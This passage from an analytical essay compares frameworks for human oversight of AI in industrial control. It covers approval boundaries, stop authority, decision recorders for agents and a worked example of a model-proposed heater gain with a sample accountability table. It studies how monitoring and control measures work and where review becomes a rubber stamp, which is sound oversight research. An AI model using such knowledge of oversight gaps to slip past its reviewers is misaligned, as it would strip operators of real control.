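The framework assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, so it doesn't yet work for agents. For agents, the paper suggests advance authorisation, a cap on the number of actions, and ways to interrupt the agent and reverse what it did. The paper describes the framework as an unvalidated synthesis, and its examples come from healthcare, finance and public services. It also gives an outdated start date for the AI Act's high-risk duties.

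These roles don't help much after an incident if nobody can reconstruct what the model did. Grids already have recorders that log equipment events in order, and Zhang and colleagues want an equivalent for agents. It would save the input data, the documents the agent found, the model version and the random seed, a number that can make a model's output repeatable. A utility that runs its own model can save all of this, but one that uses a cloud service may not get the seed and can't replay the decision after the vendor withdraws that model version.

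### The frameworks side by side

| Question | CISA | Neubauer and colleagues | Sharma and Pursiainen | Ghanem | Zhang and colleagues | Chaturvedi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets limits? | Asset owner | Designers, by implication | Human in command | Accountable owner; supervisor within policy | No role named | Deploying organisation |
| Who approves? | Operators and engineers, for critical actions | Operator or reviewer at boundaries 1 and 2 | Human in the loop | Operator | A person, usually a dispatcher | A professional in the field |
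| Who monitors? | Asset owner | No role named | Human on the loop | Supervisor | A person who samples steps or watches limits | Deploying organisation |
| Who can stop it? | Operator; automatic fallback | Operator; fallback controller | Human on the loop | Supervisor; independent watchdog | Staff on duty | Reviewer can overrule an output; unresolved for agents |
| Who answers afterwards? | "Humans" | No role named | No role named | Accountable owner | No role named | Deploying organisation, with others by layer |
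| What evidence raises autonomy? | No levels; tests before live use | Field tests and safety tests, without thresholds | Proof that people can monitor, interrupt and take over | Reversible actions and a measured independent check | Performance in rare conditions, takeover drills | No levels |
| Has anyone tested the scheme? | No trial reported | One person sorted 66 studies with it | No | No | No | No |

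The schemes cover approval in more detail than what happens afterwards. Only Ghanem's makes a single named person answerable for the outcome. It is also the most clearly limited to software. Ghanem notes that physical systems would need separate treatment because their actions are often irreversible.

### Who would answer for the heater's gain?

The heater has run safely with Kc = 1.5, and a model proposes 2.4. Three of the frameworks treat this change quite differently.

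Neubauer and colleagues' second boundary requires a person to review the gain before anyone uses it. That person could be the control engineer or the process engineer who asked for the number. The process engineer could satisfy the boundary by looking at the gain of 2.4 and finding it reasonable. The paper's wider safeguards add a test on real data, but nobody is assigned to watch the first night of low flow.

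Under Ghanem's criteria, this change requires approval because a scalding swing could do serious harm, restoring the gain to 1.5 depends on somebody noticing, and there is plenty of time for a review. Under his framework, the approver should also reach a judgement before seeing the model's answer. The control engineer could first calculate the largest acceptable gain. If the plant requires a phase margin of 30 degrees at a dead time of 20 seconds, and nothing else changes at night, the limit is about 1.57, well below the proposed 2.4.

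His rule gives a different result if software automatically restores the old gain of 1.5 when a swing begins. The change would then meet every condition for full autonomy except the one about harm. The rule allows bounded autonomy in such cases, meaning the model could load gains by itself within set limits. But restoring the old gain can't undo a burn, so the plant would have to show that the software acts before the water gets dangerously hot.

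*LAAF* divides responsibility into layers that involve more parties. The model's provider is responsible for documenting the model, but not for this gain. If the engineer used an ordinary chatbot, the second layer includes the chatbot's developer, which may not know that anyone uses it to tune heaters. The control engineer is the professional in the third layer, and the company is responsible for the whole arrangement.

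If the temperature starts to swing, responsibility can therefore be traced to a named owner under Ghanem's scheme and to the company under *LAAF*. Under Neubauer and colleagues' boundary, it can be traced to whoever reviewed the gain, if anyone recorded the review.

### A sample assignment

The following example assigns responsibility for this one change. Each decision has one accountable person, and the model is listed only as a source of work.

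| Decision | Work from the model | Accountable person |
|---|---|---|
| May staff use this model for tuning? | None | Plant manager |
| Which flows and what phase margin must the loop handle? | Conditions to consider | Engineering manager |
| Which gain should go forward for review? | The proposed gain and an explanation | Process engineer |
| Does the gain meet the requirements? | A script, which the control engineer reads before using it | Control engineer |
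| Does the plant accept the remaining risk? | None | Engineering manager |
| Can the change go ahead on this shift? | None | Shift supervisor |
| Should the old gain go back in? | None | Control-room operator on duty |
| Can the new gain stay after the first night of low flow? | A summary of the recorded temperatures | Control engineer |

The technician who enters the gain doesn't decide whether it is suitable.

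If the engineering manager requires a margin of 30 degrees at night, the control engineer has to reject 2.4. The process engineer can then keep 1.5, propose a value up to about 1.57, or ask the manager to change the requirement. If the manager never mentioned night flow, the manager is responsible for that omission, but the control engineer may still have to explain why nobody questioned the requirement.

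To fulfil the duty assigned in the table, the control-room operator needs a clear threshold for restoring 1.5 and the freedom to act on it.

A small plant may not have seven people to fill these roles. One person can make several of the decisions, but the engineer who proposes the gain shouldn't also check it. An engineer from the integrator could do the check, provided the contract covers their time and allows them to reject the change.

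### Objections and replies

A single level can cover very different tasks. A heater gain and a program with 128 signals both belong at Neubauer and colleagues' second boundary, although an engineer can check the gain with a short calculation and may need days to check the program. Ghanem avoids some of this problem by assigning levels to individual actions. In his scheme, a model may attack an isolated copy of a system within set limits, but needs approval for each attack on the live system.

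The same action can need different treatment in different places. A bad controller gain may only make an office uncomfortable, but a similar mistake could wreck a boiler. Ghanem lets each organisation define low and high consequences, so two plants could apply his rule correctly and reach different levels. More detailed categories would help, but they take time to maintain, and staff under pressure may choose whichever category requires the least work.

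Critics can also object that naming a person on a chart doesn't give them enough time or authority. For example, a reviewer who received 60 proposals in an eight-hour shift and needed 15 minutes for each would need 15 hours to review them properly. If temperatures swung or a pump failed, the chart would make this reviewer the "moral crumple zone", the person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

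Ghanem replies that review by someone who lacks the necessary skill, information or time doesn't count as oversight. He suggests comparing the time reviewers take with the time they have, and how often they reject proposals with the model's known error rate. If a model is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer has approved 300 proposals in a row, about 15 of them were probably wrong.

He also expects that, when there are many decisions, checking a sample afterwards will catch more errors than asking someone to approve each one. He says this would be refuted if reviewers caught the same share of errors as the volume rose. Nobody appears to have tested this in a control room. Checking afterwards can't prevent harm, so it suits only actions that the plant can reverse in time.

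Authority is harder to measure than time. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish reviews that examine the evidence from those that only produce a signature, and note that a real review depends on the organisation's willingness to accept the consequences of an override. A plant could check what happened the last few times someone refused a change. If a project manager overruled the refusal each time, the reviewer had no real authority, even if the organisation chart showed otherwise.

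The sample assignment also leaves out the model's developer, which may know about weaknesses that plant staff can't discover themselves. One reply is that staff can judge a gain without the developer, because the phase margin is the same whoever proposed the number. That reply works for offline use, but less well for a control-room assistant that the vendor keeps updating.

A plant's contract can require the vendor to warn about improper advice, as CISA recommends, and the plant could also ask for notice of new versions. The plant manager in the sample assignment would then be accountable for refusing a tool whose vendor won't agree to these terms. In the EU, the AI Act also places duties on providers of high-risk systems, but an ordinary chatbot that suggests a controller gain is unlikely to be one. If the chatbot's developer discovers that its latest version gives poor tuning advice, it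 may have no contractual duty to tell the plant.
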